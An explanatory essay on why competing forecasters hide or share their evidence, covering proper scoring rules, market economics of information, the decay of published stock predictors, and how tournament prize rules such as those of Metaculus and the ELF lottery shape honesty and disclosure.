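# Secrecy and sharing among competing forecasters, and what they mean for forecasting AI risk

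## What is a forecasting edge, and what can a forecaster share?

Forecasting, in the narrow sense, means putting a probability on an event whose outcome people can later check, such as a candidate winning an election, a ceasefire lasting until June, or a company releasing a product before the end of the year. Between 2011 and 2015, a research agency of the US intelligence community sponsored a tournament in which thousands of people forecast the answers to several hundred geopolitical questions, and a university team, the Good Judgment Project, won. The practice has since spread to public tournaments, online markets where people bet on elections, and AI systems that forecast on their own.

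In many of these settings, accurate forecasters gain money or standing, so they have a reason to keep quiet about how they do it. The people who rely on their forecasts would mostly prefer to know. How serious this conflict is depends on how organisers measure accuracy and what a forecaster could keep secret.

### Scoring a probability

A 70% forecast is never simply right or wrong, so forecasters need a way to score probabilities. The usual method is the Brier score, from *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950). For a yes/no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way.

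Brier's original formula added up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, both rain and no rain, which doubles the score for a yes/no question and gives a scale from 0 to 2. The Good Judgment Project kept that scale, so a 50% forecast scored 0.5 (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024, *Crowd Prediction Systems*). Scores below use the 0-to-1 scale.

Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters into "hedging", by which he meant forecasting something other than what they thought would occur. The squared gap has this property, and the algebra is short. Suppose a forecaster believes the event has probability *q* and reports *r*. With probability *q* the event happens and she scores (1 − *r*)²; otherwise she scores *r*². Her expected score is

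*q*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *q*)*r*² = *q*(1 − *q*) + (*q* − *r*)².

She can't change the first term, which depends only on how uncertain she is about the event. The second term is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when *r* = *q*. Someone who believes 75% but says 90%, perhaps to look decisive, expects to lose an extra 0.0225, and saying 100% would raise that to 0.0625. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls a scoring rule strictly proper when the true belief is the only report with the best expected score.

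This guarantee covers only the reported probability, so a forecaster who cares only about her Brier score has a reason to report it honestly but no reason to explain it. The guarantee is also easy to lose. Gneiting and Raftery point out that skill scores, which restate a score as an improvement over some reference forecast, are generally not proper even when the underlying score is.

### What counts as an edge

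A Brier score alone is weak evidence of skill, because anyone can get a near-perfect score by forecasting no rain in a desert. A competitor wants to beat the other available forecasts on the same questions, such as the crowd's forecast or the market price, and her edge is whatever lets her expect to do so.

The formula above also gives the size of an edge. Let *m* be the crowd's probability, and let *q* be the correct probability given everything the forecaster knows. The crowd's expected score is then *q*(1 − *q*) + (*q* − *m*)², so she expects to beat it by (*q* − *m*)². If *m* is a market price, she expects to make *q* − *m* dollars on each contract she buys that pays one dollar if the event happens. For example, if the price is 60 cents and the correct probability is 70%, she expects to make ten cents a contract. The same difference in probability would give her an expected advantage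 of 0.01 in Brier score. Because the difference is squared, small edges have little effect on scores, and it can take a great many questions to tell a slightly better forecaster from a lucky one.

Crane and Strumpf (2026), in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*, ran a test of this kind on the 2024 US elections. They checked whether a trader could have made money by betting on a forecasting model against prices on the regulated exchange Kalshi. Betting on the leading poll-based models would not have made money in any group of presidential contests. Betting on the news site FiveThirtyEight's model would have made money across 24 House races, where it scored 0.192 against the market's 0.241 (lower is better). Kalshi had opened those House contracts only six days before the vote, and they drew under $250,000 in total, so there was probably little money available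 to correct wrong prices. The presidential result is weaker evidence than the number of contests suggests, because Trump won nationally and in all seven battleground states, and any forecaster who leaned his way would have looked good in all of them.

Edges come from facts, from methods and from judgement.

The most obvious edge is knowing facts that other forecasters don't, though using them is sometimes illegal. OpenAI fired an employee who had allegedly used confidential company information to bet on prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. In late March 2026, the betting platform Polymarket published rules that forbid trading on stolen confidential information, trading on illegal tips, and betting by people in a position to shape the outcome, as Fortune (2026) reported. Many factual edges are lawful, though, such as having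 read a court filing that no other forecaster has read.

A method is a repeatable procedure for making better forecasts from information that others could also have. The AI system in *AIA Forecaster* (2025) gathers evidence through a pipeline based on the idea that research is iterative, since a key detail in one article can prompt dozens of further searches. The Good Judgment Project had a method for combining forecasts. Atanasov and colleagues report that its algorithm favoured recent forecasts and gave the most accurate member of the ordinary teams about 16 times the weight of the median member.

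Judgement is whatever lets one person forecast better than another who has the same facts and follows the same procedure. It is hard to observe directly, but *Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) estimates it from the Good Judgment Project's data. Its model splits forecasting error into bias (leaning systematically too high or too low), noise (scatter unrelated to the outcome) and missing information. The paper compares untrained individuals with superforecasters, the top 2% whom the project picked out each season, on forecasts made 30 days before the outcome was known. Superforecasters' lower noise improved on the untrained group's Brier score by 23.5%, their lower bias by 15.0%, and their additional information by 8.1%. These figures mix talent with teamwork, because superforecasters were selected for their performance and then worked in teams. Still, most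 of their advantage came from less noise and bias rather than more information. This fits with an earlier result, cited by Atanasov and colleagues, that elite forecasters in team polls were more accurate than professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

### The number, the reasons, the sources and the method

A forecaster can share four things: her number, say 75%; the reasons that led her to it; her sources, meaning the documents, data or conversations behind those reasons; and her method, meaning the search procedure, the code and the weights. Forecasters call the written reasons and sources a rationale, and most platforms leave it optional.

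These carry very different amounts of information. In *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts*, Li, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a panel of AI agents that forecast together, and they let the agents exchange arguments and the cited documents but not probabilities. They reasoned that a probability compresses an agent's whole view into a single figure. It cannot show the other agents which document is behind a disagreement, and in practice it anchors their estimates. *LEAP* (2026) takes the sharing of reasons further. Its language model separately rates how strongly each piece of evidence bears on the answer, and a fixed formula combines the ratings, so a reader can audit the forecast item by item.

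A forecaster can reveal information just by sharing a probability. Sempere and Lawsen (2021) observe in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* that if forecasters can see each other's probabilities, and one with a good record forecasts 100% without commenting, that may be enough for others to infer that she has private information. Her rivals then learn which outcome the information favors, but not what the information is.

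Judgement is the hardest thing to share. Teaching can pass on some of it. In the data Satopää and colleagues analysed, training in probabilistic reasoning made individual forecasters less noisy, which improved their Brier scores by 6.2%. But a good forecaster can mostly share what her judgement produces in each case, not the judgement itself. She can therefore discuss her edge more safely than a forecaster whose edge comes from knowing a fact, who loses it by revealing the fact.

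### Who pays, and for what

How much forecasters share depends a good deal on where their reward comes from, and there are three main arrangements.

In a tournament, people submit probabilities and the organisers rank or pay them by accuracy against the other entrants. The Good Judgment Project was a mild version because its money rewarded taking part. Everyone who made at least 25 forecasts received a gift certificate of $150, later $250. The project also ranked forecasters on a public leaderboard and invited the top 2% to become superforecasters. Other tournaments pay cash prizes to the top few.

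In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as an estimate of the event's probability. If a contract that pays one dollar trades at 30 cents, the implied chance is about 30%. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% buys, which pushes the price up. If she is right, she earns money on average for correcting the price, while someone who agrees with the price can't expect to profit.

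Open forecasters publish their forecasts along with the reasons, data or code, and make their living from a grant, a salary or a reputation rather than from beating rivals. Government weather forecasting is an older, related practice. Brier first tested his score on experimental six-hour rain forecasts by his colleagues at the Weather Bureau, who drew a salary whether or not someone else did better. One person can belong to two camps, as the statistician Nate Silver did in 2024 when he published an election model while he was a paid adviser to Polymarket.

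### Two forecasters, two signals

In a small numerical example, an event has a prior probability of 50%. Two forecasters, Ana and Ben, each receive a signal, a private piece of evidence that points to yes or no. Each signal is right 75% of the time, and the two are independent given the outcome, so an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely.

Suppose Ana's signal points to yes. It does so 75% of the time when the event is going to happen and 25% of the time when it isn't, so the odds move from 1:1 to 3:1 and her forecast is 75%. Her expected Brier score is 0.75 × 0.25² + 0.25 × 0.75² = 0.1875, compared with 0.25 for someone with no signal. The same is true for Ben.

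Now suppose they pool their signals. If both point to yes, the odds triple twice, to 9:1, and the right forecast is 90%. The signals agree, on yes or on no, 62.5% of the time, and the expected score is then 0.09. In the other 37.5% of cases they cancel out, the forecast returns to 50%, and the score is 0.25. The overall expected score is 0.15.

| What goes into the forecast | Possible forecasts | Expected Brier score |
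|---|---|---|
| The prior only | 50% | 0.25 |
| One signal | 25% or 75% | 0.1875 |
| The average of Ana's and Ben's forecasts | 25%, 50% or 75% | 0.164 |
| Both signals, pooled | 10%, 50% or 90% | 0.15 |

In a tournament, Ana can stay ahead of Ben by keeping her signal private. In a market, she can use it to buy a contract for 50 cents that she values at 75. An open forecaster would publish it.

In the third row of the table, two people share only their numbers, and their forecasts of 75% average to 75%, although their combined evidence supports 90%. Satopää and Ungar (2015) proved in *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* that a weighted average of differing, well-calibrated forecasts is always underconfident. Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, trace part of this underconfidence to forecasters sensibly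 keeping their forecasts closer to 50% because they know they are missing information. The average is just as cautious, even though the group as a whole is missing much less. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues found in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators* that averaging helps on geopolitical questions almost entirely by cancelling noise, while markets and more elaborate statistical methods also extract information.

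Two 75% forecasts don't always combine to 90%. If Ana and Ben read the same report, there is only one signal, and 75% is correct. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) gives an example with coins. Somebody picks at random between a fair coin and a two-headed coin, and flips it. Two forecasters each see heads, and each correctly says there is a 2/3 chance that the coin is two-headed. If they watched the same flip, the pooled answer is still 2/3. If they watched different flips of it, the pooled answer is 4/5. Both forecasters say 2/3 in either case, so someone who sees only their forecasts can't tell which pooled answer is right.

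When Ana and Ben both forecast 75%, mistaking one shared signal for two independent ones, or the reverse, adds 0.0225 to their audience's expected squared error. An aggregator who initially thinks the two cases equally likely should forecast about 81% after seeing both forecasts. That is closer to 75%, the right forecast if they share a signal, than to 90%, the right forecast if their signals are independent. Their agreement makes a shared signal more likely, because forecasters who share a signal always agree and independent ones agree only 62.5% of the time.

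The standard statistical correction is extremizing, which pushes the average away from 50% by raising its odds to some power. In the example, the right power is 2 if the signals are separate and 1 if they are the same. According to Atanasov and colleagues, the Good Judgment Project used past seasons to estimate powers of 1.5 for ordinary teams and 1.32 for teams of superforecasters, which would turn 75% into about 84% and 81%. Those values came from larger groups and also correct for noise, so they don't directly measure how much the forecasters' evidence overlaps. They are also averages over many past questions. Ana and Ben could find out how much their evidence overlaps on this particular question by saying where they got it.

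## Why does an edge lose value when it is shared?

If Ana and Ben tell each other where their signals came from, both can make better forecasts. Whether Ana wants to share depends on how she earns her money. Suppose she trades, and expects to make 25 cents on each contract she buys at 50 cents. Once she publishes her signal, nobody who believes her will sell for much less than 75 cents, so buying more earns her little or nothing. Her evidence is as good as before, but she profited from the gap between her estimate and the price, and that gap has closed.

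### Private gain and public benefit

Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information and the Reward to Inventive Activity*, distinguishes what information is worth to the only person who has it from what it is worth to everyone together. He starts with foreknowledge, which is early knowledge of something that will eventually be obvious to everyone, such as next year's weather. The answers to most forecasting questions are of this kind.

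In his example, everyone has 100 units of corn now and will have 200 next year if the year is good, or 80 if it is bad. People can trade claims on next year's corn. A claim to one unit in a good year costs 0.3 units of today's corn, and a claim to one unit in a bad year costs 0.5. One man learns that next year will be good. He sells his 80 bad-year claims, which only he knows are worthless, for 40 units and buys 133 more good-year claims. He will have 333 units next year instead of 200.

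If everyone learns that the year will be good, the man can't profit from the news. Bad-year claims become worthless, nobody buys his, and each person ends up with the 200 units of corn they would have had anyway. One person would pay a good deal to learn this secret alone, but the community as a whole should pay nothing for it, because his extra corn comes from the people who bought his bad-year claims.

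The news becomes useful to the community when people can change what they produce. Hirshleifer adds an investment that turns one unit of corn now into 2.5 units next year, but the investor must choose whether it yields corn in a good year or a bad one. At the original prices everyone invests for the bad year, because a claim to 2.5 units in a bad year sells for 1.25 units now, and the same claim for a good year sells for only 0.75. The man who secretly knows that the year will be good also invests for the bad year, and sells the claims before anyone finds out. His correct forecast makes him richer but doesn't produce any more corn. A public announcement would, because everyone would then invest for the good year.

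### Trade, sell or publish

Ana has three ways to profit from her signal, and they tell the public different amounts.

If she trades on it, other people see only the price rising from 50 cents towards 75, and a patient trader can delay even that by buying slowly.

Selling the signal could earn Ana more than betting on it herself, because her own savings would no longer limit the size of the bet. The public learns nothing until her customers trade, and the more customers she has, the less the signal is worth to each of them. The harder problem is proving that the signal is good, since, as Hirshleifer notes, anyone could claim to have valuable foreknowledge. Ana can show a buyer her past record, but the most convincing proof is the evidence itself, and a buyer who has seen it no longer needs to pay. Companies that sell AI forecasts have the same problem.

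If Ana publishes, everyone can learn her reasons as well as her number, but she can still profit if she buys first. In the corn example, the informed man does best by putting all his wealth into good-year claims at 0.3 and then announcing the news, which lifts their price to 0.5. Ana could likewise buy at 50 cents, publish, and sell at about 75. Her expected profit is the same 25 cents as if she had waited for the event, but she gets it sooner and avoids the 25% chance that the contract pays nothing. Fund managers who already hold a stock have a similar reason to talk about it. This incentive to disclose also rewards exaggeration, so a reader of such evidence should want to know what the writer owns.

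Trading on information may still not pay for the work of finding it. Hirshleifer's example is Eli Whitney, who spent years trying, largely without success, to enforce his patent on the cotton gin. Whitney was the first to know that cotton would soon be much cheaper to process, and he could have bet on the price of cotton or of the land that grew it. But he could bet only what he had or could borrow, and the price of cotton also depended on many other things.

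### Why some advantage has to survive

Trading on information closes the gap, but prices don't end up reflecting everything. Grossman and Stiglitz (1980) argue in *On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* that if prices did, nobody would pay to find anything out.

Their model has an asset whose return is *u* = *θ* + *ε*. Any trader can learn *θ* by paying a cost *c*, and nobody can learn *ε*. Traders who don't pay see only the price, but they know from experience how prices relate to returns. They can't work out *θ* exactly from the price because the supply of the asset varies at random, so a high price could mean good news or low supply.

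Suppose nobody pays. The price then contains no information about *θ*, and if *c* is low enough, a trader gains by paying. As more traders follow her, their advantage shrinks for two reasons. Their buying and selling ties the price more closely to *θ*, so the others can infer more of it for free, and there are fewer uninformed people left to trade against. The process stops when paying and not paying are equally attractive, which happens when

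*e*ᵃᶜ × √( Var(*u* | *θ*) / Var(*u* | *w*) ) = 1.

Here *a* measures how much traders dislike risk, and *w* is the noisy version of *θ* that the price reveals. Var(*u* | *θ*) is the uncertainty left for a trader who bought the fact, and Var(*u* | *w*) is the uncertainty left for one who only watched the price. The first factor reflects the cost of the fact, and the square root reflects its benefit. Rearranged, the condition is that Var(*u* | *w*) equals *e*²ᵃᶜ times Var(*u* | *θ*). If *ac* is 0.05, a trader who only watches the price must face about 10.5% more variance than one who buys the fact. When information gets cheaper, this gap narrows and prices reveal more.

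Without the random supply, the market has no equilibrium. If any traders pay to learn *θ*, the price reveals it completely, so each of them would do better to stop paying and infer *θ* from the price. But if they all stop, the price reveals nothing about *θ*, and it is worth paying again.

The argument applies only to information that costs something to get, and it assumes that trading profit is the only reward for getting it. Brier's colleagues at the Weather Bureau, by contrast, earned salaries. The argument also assumes that uninformed traders can take account of the price in the very trade that sets it. In the model in *Revealing information* (Allmis, Pin and Vega Redondo, 2026), traders commit to their orders before they see the price, so an informed trader who keeps quiet makes money even though the resulting price reveals everything she knew. In this model she needs only a head start,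 not permanent secrecy.

### How fast a published edge fades

Finance is an unusually good place to measure this loss, because academics have published hundreds of ways to predict which stocks will do better than others. A typical predictor is a company's recent price rise or some ratio from its accounts. The data are public, so the edge is a method rather than a secret fact.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability?*, followed 97 predictors from 80 studies, using data up to 2013. For each predictor, they simulated buying the highest-ranked fifth of stocks and betting against the lowest-ranked fifth, then compared returns in three periods.

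| Period | Average length | Average return per month | Estimated fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original study's data | 323 months | 0.582% | |
| After the data ended, before publication | 56 months | 0.402% | 26% |
| After publication | 156 months | 0.264% | 58% |

(The estimated falls compare each predictor with itself, so they differ slightly from what the averages imply.)

The middle period separates two explanations for the decline. If a predictor was a fluke of the original data, it should stop working as soon as those data end, whether or not anyone has read the paper. McLean and Pontiff therefore treat 26% as the most that flukes can explain, and attribute the other 32 percentage points to traders learning from the publication. They call the 32 points a lower bound, since some traders will have seen the work before it appeared in a journal. They also found that trading volume in the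 affected stocks rose after publication, and that the remaining returns were lower for stocks that were cheap to trade.

Trading also became cheaper over these decades, which would have reduced returns even without publication. When McLean and Pontiff compare predictors only with others in the same month, the total fall is still 53%, but the part after publication shrinks from 32 percentage points to about 22.

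In *Does Peer-Reviewed Research Help Predict Stock Returns?*, Chen, Lopez-Lira and Zimmermann (2022) had a computer search 29,000 accounting ratios, with no theory to guide it, for any that had predicted returns over the same periods as the published studies. After those periods, the ratios it found kept 51% of their original returns, compared with 53% for the published predictors. If publication caused most of the decline, the ratios from the search should have kept more of their returns than the published predictors did.

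Publication may still explain part of the fall, because many of the strongest ratios captured the same themes as published papers, such as heavy investment or new share issues. Traders who had read the papers would have reduced the returns on those ratios too. Flukes don't seem to be the main explanation. *Publication Bias in Asset Pricing Research* (Chen and Zimmermann, 2022) estimates that statistical exaggeration makes up only 10 to 15% of published returns. Most of the fall is therefore probably real, but publication's share of it is less certain than the 32 points suggest. An edge built on public data can also fade while its owner keeps it secret, because other people find it.

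Publication alone doesn't always reduce an edge's value. Jacobs and Müller (2020), in *Anomalies across the globe*, studied 241 predictors in 39 stock markets and found a reliable fall in returns after publication only in the United States. Investors in the other 38 markets could read the same journals, but Jacobs and Müller suggest that barriers to trading kept the knowledge from moving prices there.

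Published predictors of US stock returns now earn little. Chen and Welch (2026), in *What Useful Alphas?*, found that the median return on about 200 of them was 0.48% a month up to 2005 and 0.19% afterwards. Without the smallest companies, whose shares are expensive to trade, the later figure is 0.07%, which even small trading costs would wipe out. They conclude that the predictors were real but that investors, helped by publication and cheaper trading, have "traded away" the profits.

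Ana's signal would fade much faster than this. A fact loses its trading value about as soon as people read and believe it. A method takes longer, because others have to adopt it and put money behind it. The predictors McLean and Pontiff studied still earned a bit under half their original return over the roughly thirteen years after publication.

### When rivals share anyway

Ana could share with Ben alone. Suppose each can buy a fixed number of contracts at 50 cents. If they swap signals, they will find that the signals agree 62.5% of the time, and each contract then has an expected profit of 40 cents. Otherwise the signals cancel and they don't trade. Ana's expected profit averages 25 cents for each contract she could buy, the same as she makes by herself, because Ben's signal improves her forecast but never reverses her bet. Ben also now wants to buy the same contracts. The swap helps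 her only if it lets her bet more when they agree, or save her money for other questions.

Rivals have more reason to talk when one's idea helps the other to have the next one. Economists have modelled this as a conversation in which two competing firms take turns, and each idea cuts the costs of any firm that knows it. Let *s* be the share of customers for whom the firms compete, *p* the chance that the listener can build a further idea on the one just heard, and *b* the value of each new idea relative to the last.

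A firm with an idea worth 1 can stay silent and keep an advantage worth *s* on the contested customers. If it shares, it gives up that advantage but can expect further ideas worth *pb* + (*pb*)² + …, on which it profits only from the customers it has to itself. So sharing is worthwhile if

(1 − *s*) × *pb* / (1 − *pb*) ≥ *s*, which simplifies to *pb* ≥ *s*.

With *p* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.95, the firms talk honestly as long as they compete for less than about 47% of their customers. In a winner-take-all contest, *s* is close to 1, so they don't talk.

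The result depends on the ideas building on each other. In a single exchange of signals, Ana does best to take Ben's and keep hers, because he has his whether or not she is honest with him. Honest sharing is more promising in research, where one document often leads to the next search. Even there, good ideas don't spread far, because a firm that passes a finished idea to a third competitor gives away everything learned so far in the hope of one more step. With the same *p* and *b*, and with 10% of customers contested between neighbours, a firm will pass on an idea only if it took six steps or fewer to develop.

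A trader may also share information to deter her rivals. In the model of Allmis and colleagues, the informed trader tells her contacts what she knows when the news is neither very good nor very bad. Moderate news discourages them from buying, which lowers the price she pays. She keeps extreme news to herself, though it is what others would most like to hear.

### What secrecy costs

Secrecy gives traders a reason to pay for research, but much of the spending can be wasted. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, every informed trader pays *c* for the same fact. If fifty traders each spend $1,000 to learn it, they spend $50,000 on a fact that one of them could have found and published for $1,000. The spending can also exceed any benefit to the public. Hirshleifer imagines a horse race that costs $100 to run and gives society $5 worth of knowledge about which horse is fastest. An owner who expects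 to win $90 by betting on his own horse won't pay for the race alone, but several such owners will split the cost, even though they can't all have the fastest horse.

Secrecy also makes mistakes last longer. Ana's signal is wrong a quarter of the time, and if she keeps her source private, nobody else can spot a misreading. By contrast, Chen and Zimmermann have put data and code for 207 of the stock predictors online and correct errors every year. Their reconstructions closely match the original results. They could also check an earlier team's claim that most such findings failed to replicate. Only about 26% of the strategies that team tested had been clearly significant in the original papers, so many of the "failures" were of results that nobody had established.

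A trading firm that discovered the same predictors would have had good reason to hide them. Academics published them because universities and journals reward publication, so they didn't need trading profits to cover the cost of finding them.

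## Do tournaments reward forecasters for hiding what they know?

In a market, Ana's evidence loses its value because the price moves. A tournament has no market price, so she could publish her evidence without making her own forecasts less accurate. But publishing it would improve Ben's forecasts, and tournaments pay people for forecasting better than their rivals.

### The sharing game

Suppose Ana and Ben each decide, before either forecasts, whether to share their signal with the other. The organiser gives each a relative score, here the gap between their two Brier scores. A forecaster with one signal expects a Brier score of 0.1875, and a forecaster with both expects 0.15.

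| | Ben shares | Ben hides |
|---|---|---|
| Ana shares | Both score 0.15 and tie | Ben leads by 0.0375 |
| Ana hides | Ana leads by 0.0375 | Both score 0.1875 and tie |

Ana does better by hiding what she knows, whatever Ben does. If he shares, she leads instead of tying, and if he hides, she ties instead of falling behind. Ben faces the same choice, so both hide what they know, and both forecast less accurately than they could have.

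When both hide what they know, neither ranks lower than if both had shared, because they tie either way. But whoever wanted the forecast gets a less accurate one. If Ana and Ben also care about accuracy for its own sake, both would prefer that both shared. But Ana's accuracy depends on what Ben tells her, not on what she tells him, so if she wants even slightly to beat him, her best choice is to hide what she knows.

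A bigger field makes private deals attractive. Suppose ten forecasters each have an independent signal. If Ana and Ben privately swap theirs, each expects to beat the average of the other nine by 0.033. If Ana takes Ben's signal and gives nothing back, she expects to lead by 0.0375, too small a gain to justify losing a partner. Publishing is much worse for her, since all nine rivals could add her signal to their own, and she would trail them by 0.0375. So competition in a large field pushes forecasters to share privately in small groups.

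Organisers try to limit this. The general competition rules of Metaculus (2025), an online platform that runs many public tournaments, forbid people to enter as a team under one account unless a contest specifically allows it. Forecasts must also be the entrant's own work. These rules prevent pooled entries but would hardly stop two entrants from talking.

### What prize money did to comments

The main early evidence that forecasters respond to this incentive comes from Sempere and Lawsen, who looked in 2021 at how people behaved on the large public platforms. One of their cases is a Metaculus tournament on AI, which began in December 2020 and had a prize fund of $50,000. According to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Progress Discussion*, $43,500 was for accuracy and $6,500 was for the five best essays on the long-term future of AI. The first round drew few forecasts, and the organisers then made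 comments a condition of winning. The Metaculus rules for the two later rounds required entrants to leave at least three comments, on any questions in the round. A forecaster could easily meet this requirement by commenting on questions where she had no information she wanted to keep private.

One of the platform's top ten forecasters told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less over time, especially in tournaments with money, "due to realizing that it's better for me not to share." Sempere and Lawsen also counted how often each of the top ten commented on the questions they forecast, and found rates from 0.7% to 60%, with a median of 9%.

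The quotation is better evidence than the comment counts, because writing comments takes time and there is no comparison group of equally good forecasters with nothing to win. Most forecasts on Good Judgment Open, a public site descended from the Good Judgment Project, also have blank comments. One of the top ten forecasters commented on 60% of questions, so sharing doesn't rule out success.

Sempere and Lawsen worry more about selection. Even if nobody hides anything on purpose, forecasters who share what they know help those who don't, so the secretive ones should rise in the rankings over many tournaments. Sempere and Lawsen also point out that forecasters have an incentive to mislead rivals, as with the fake polls that have fooled people betting on elections, though they didn't think this was an urgent problem for tournaments.

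One reply is that hiding reasons achieves little where rivals can see each forecaster's probability, as they can on Good Judgment Open. Suppose Ben has told Ana his signal, and he can see her original 75% but not her source. He thinks there is a 50% chance that they read the same report. If he adjusts sensibly and the signals are in fact independent, his expected score is about 0.155, compared with 0.15 if she had told him everything. Keeping quiet about her source therefore gives Ana a lead of only about 0.005.

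This protection is weaker where forecasters see only a summary of the crowd. The main figure on Metaculus is a median, and one well-informed person barely moves it.

Another reply is that forecasters who explain their reasoning get corrected. But if all of Ana's rivals use her signal, she breaks even only when the corrections improve her own forecast by as much as a second signal would.

Sempere and Lawsen also found that the communities on Metaculus and Good Judgment Open collaborated and frowned on people who sought accuracy at others' expense. They were not sure these norms would survive larger prizes.

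### When only the top places pay

Many tournaments pay only the top few, which gives forecasters a reason to report probabilities they don't believe. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example in which two forecasters compete for one prize by predicting one event. One believes its probability is 80% and the other believes 90%. If both are honest, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 95% instead, she wins whenever the event happens, which she thinks has an 80% chance. Her expected Brier score gets worse, but her chance of winning the prize quadruples.

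Witkowski and colleagues quote the winner of a 2017 contest to forecast college basketball games on Kaggle, a site for machine learning competitions. He built one model of the games and another of what his competitors were likely to submit, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen simulated how much a forecaster could gain by distorting her forecasts. They put a forecaster who knew the true probability distribution behind each question into a tournament with about 30 rivals and five questions, which asked for a range of values rather than yes or no. When she reported honestly, she finished in the top three 13.46% of the time, not much above the 10% expected from luck alone. This rose to 16.2% when she distorted one forecast and 17.3% when she distorted two, though the second increase is small enough to be partly simulation noise. In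 tournaments with around ten or more questions, distorting a single forecast helped her much less.

Their simulation of a ten-question contest on yes/no events had a more worrying result. Some skilled forecasters randomly changed their forecast to 0% or 100% on the question they were least sure about, and they reached the top five more often than any other group. Skilled forecasters who reported honestly reached it least often, behind even unskilled forecasters, who sometimes got lucky.

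Distortion also gives forecasters another reason for silence. Someone who reports 95% while believing 80% can't write an honest explanation of her number.

Exaggeration isn't always bad for the audience. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which the simple average of forecasts distorted by competition is more accurate than the average of honest ones. Averaging makes forecasts too cautious, and the exaggeration partly offsets this. Extremizing the average of honest forecasts can do the same.

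Some scoring rules reward forecasters for withholding forecasts even without prizes. If a platform ranks people by their average Brier score, forecasters do best to skip uncertain questions. Suppose Ana averages 0.1875, which is the score she would expect from an exact forecast of 25% or 75%. She should expect any question with a true probability between those two to worsen her average, even if she knew that probability exactly, so she does better to skip it.

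Sempere and Lawsen also showed that the rule on Good Judgment Open wasn't proper. The site averaged a forecaster's score over the time a question was open, even if it closed early. Suppose an event has a 10% chance of happening in two weeks, and otherwise the question resolves as no after a year. A forecast for the first two weeks makes up the whole score if the event happens, but only two weeks out of 52 if it doesn't. Reporting 74% for those two weeks gives the best expected score. Good Judgment told them that it already knew about the problem and had raised it during the original intelligence tournament, where the other participants voted not to fix it. The private platform used by its superforecasters has a proper rule.

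### How Metaculus scores and pays now

Metaculus has changed its rules since then. Its *Scores FAQ* explains that it uses the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Like the Brier score, it is strictly proper. A Peer score is the average difference between one person's logarithmic score and everyone else's, multiplied by 100. The Peer scores on any question add up to zero, so whatever Ana's comment gains for other people comes out of her own score. If she heard Ben's signal and hid hers, she would expect to gain about 10 Peer points a question and he would expect to lose 10.

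Since March 2024, Metaculus has ranked tournament entrants by the sum of their Peer scores. Each person's share of the prize fund is proportional to the square of that sum, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. A skipped question scores zero. In tournaments ending after 1 June 2025, Metaculus doesn't pay prizes below $50 and gives that money to higher scorers.

Sylvain explains in *New Tournament Scoring* that dividing prizes in proportion to forecasters' unsquared total scores would have spread the money too thinly. When Metaculus compared the options on its past tournaments, the old formula gave the best forecaster an average of 41% of the prizes and the top ten together 61%. Squared Peer scores would have given the best forecaster 21% and the top ten 73%.

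Basing prizes on the square of each forecaster's total score removes most of the incentive to gamble for a top place. Some remains, because an even chance of scoring 100 or 300 in total gives an average square of 50,000, while a certain 200 gives 40,000. Over many independent questions the gambles tend to cancel out, and Metaculus calls the method "essentially proper" when there are enough questions.

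Forecasters still have an incentive to hide what they know, and squaring their totals to divide the prizes makes it strongest for the best forecasters. When a forecaster's total is twice as large, each further point adds about twice as much to its square. If sharing lowered the leader's total by a tenth, a 21% share of the prizes would fall to under 18%, even if her rivals gained nothing.

Some of the rules reward forecasters for sharing their forecasts early. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the whole time a question is open and counts it as zero until she forecasts, so she loses points by withholding a good forecast. If the question ends early, the remaining days also count as zero, which avoids the flaw in Good Judgment Open's rule.

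But an early forecast is easy to copy. Suppose a third entrant with no information of her own submits the average of Ana's and Ben's forecasts. Her expected Brier score is 0.164, about 0.023 better than either of theirs. Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, a top-50 Metaculus forecaster, thought that under the 2021 scoring somebody could reach the top 100 within a few months by copying the crowd without thinking. Metaculus now often hides the crowd's forecast at the start of a tournament question, and sometimes gives that period extra weight. This protects people who do their own research, but it also hides the crowd's forecast from the public during that period.

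### A lottery that rewards honest numbers

Organisers could avoid the distortion from rank-based prizes by paying everyone according to their score. But as Witkowski and colleagues point out, one large prize attracts more attention, costs less to administer and can be legally simpler. They prove that with only one prize, no method of choosing the winner can always make honesty strictly the best strategy unless it involves chance. Without chance, there are only a few possible results, so many small changes to a forecast don't affect who wins.

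Their solution is the Event Lotteries Forecasting Competition Mechanism, or ELF, which uses scores to set each entrant's chance in a lottery. With *n* entrants and one event, entrant *i* wins with probability

*f*ᵢ = 1/*n* + (1/*n*) × (*R*ᵢ − the average *R* of the other entrants),

where *R* is a proper score between 0 and 1, such as one minus the Brier score. Everyone starts with an equal chance, and doing better or worse than the others moves it up or down. The chances always add up to one. A forecaster can't change the other entrants' scores through her own report, so she maximises her chance of winning by maximising her own expected score, and therefore by reporting what she believes. For several events, ELF averages these chances. (Simply dividing each person's score by the total would not work, because the total depends on the outcome, and forecasters would shade their numbers towards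 unlikely results.)

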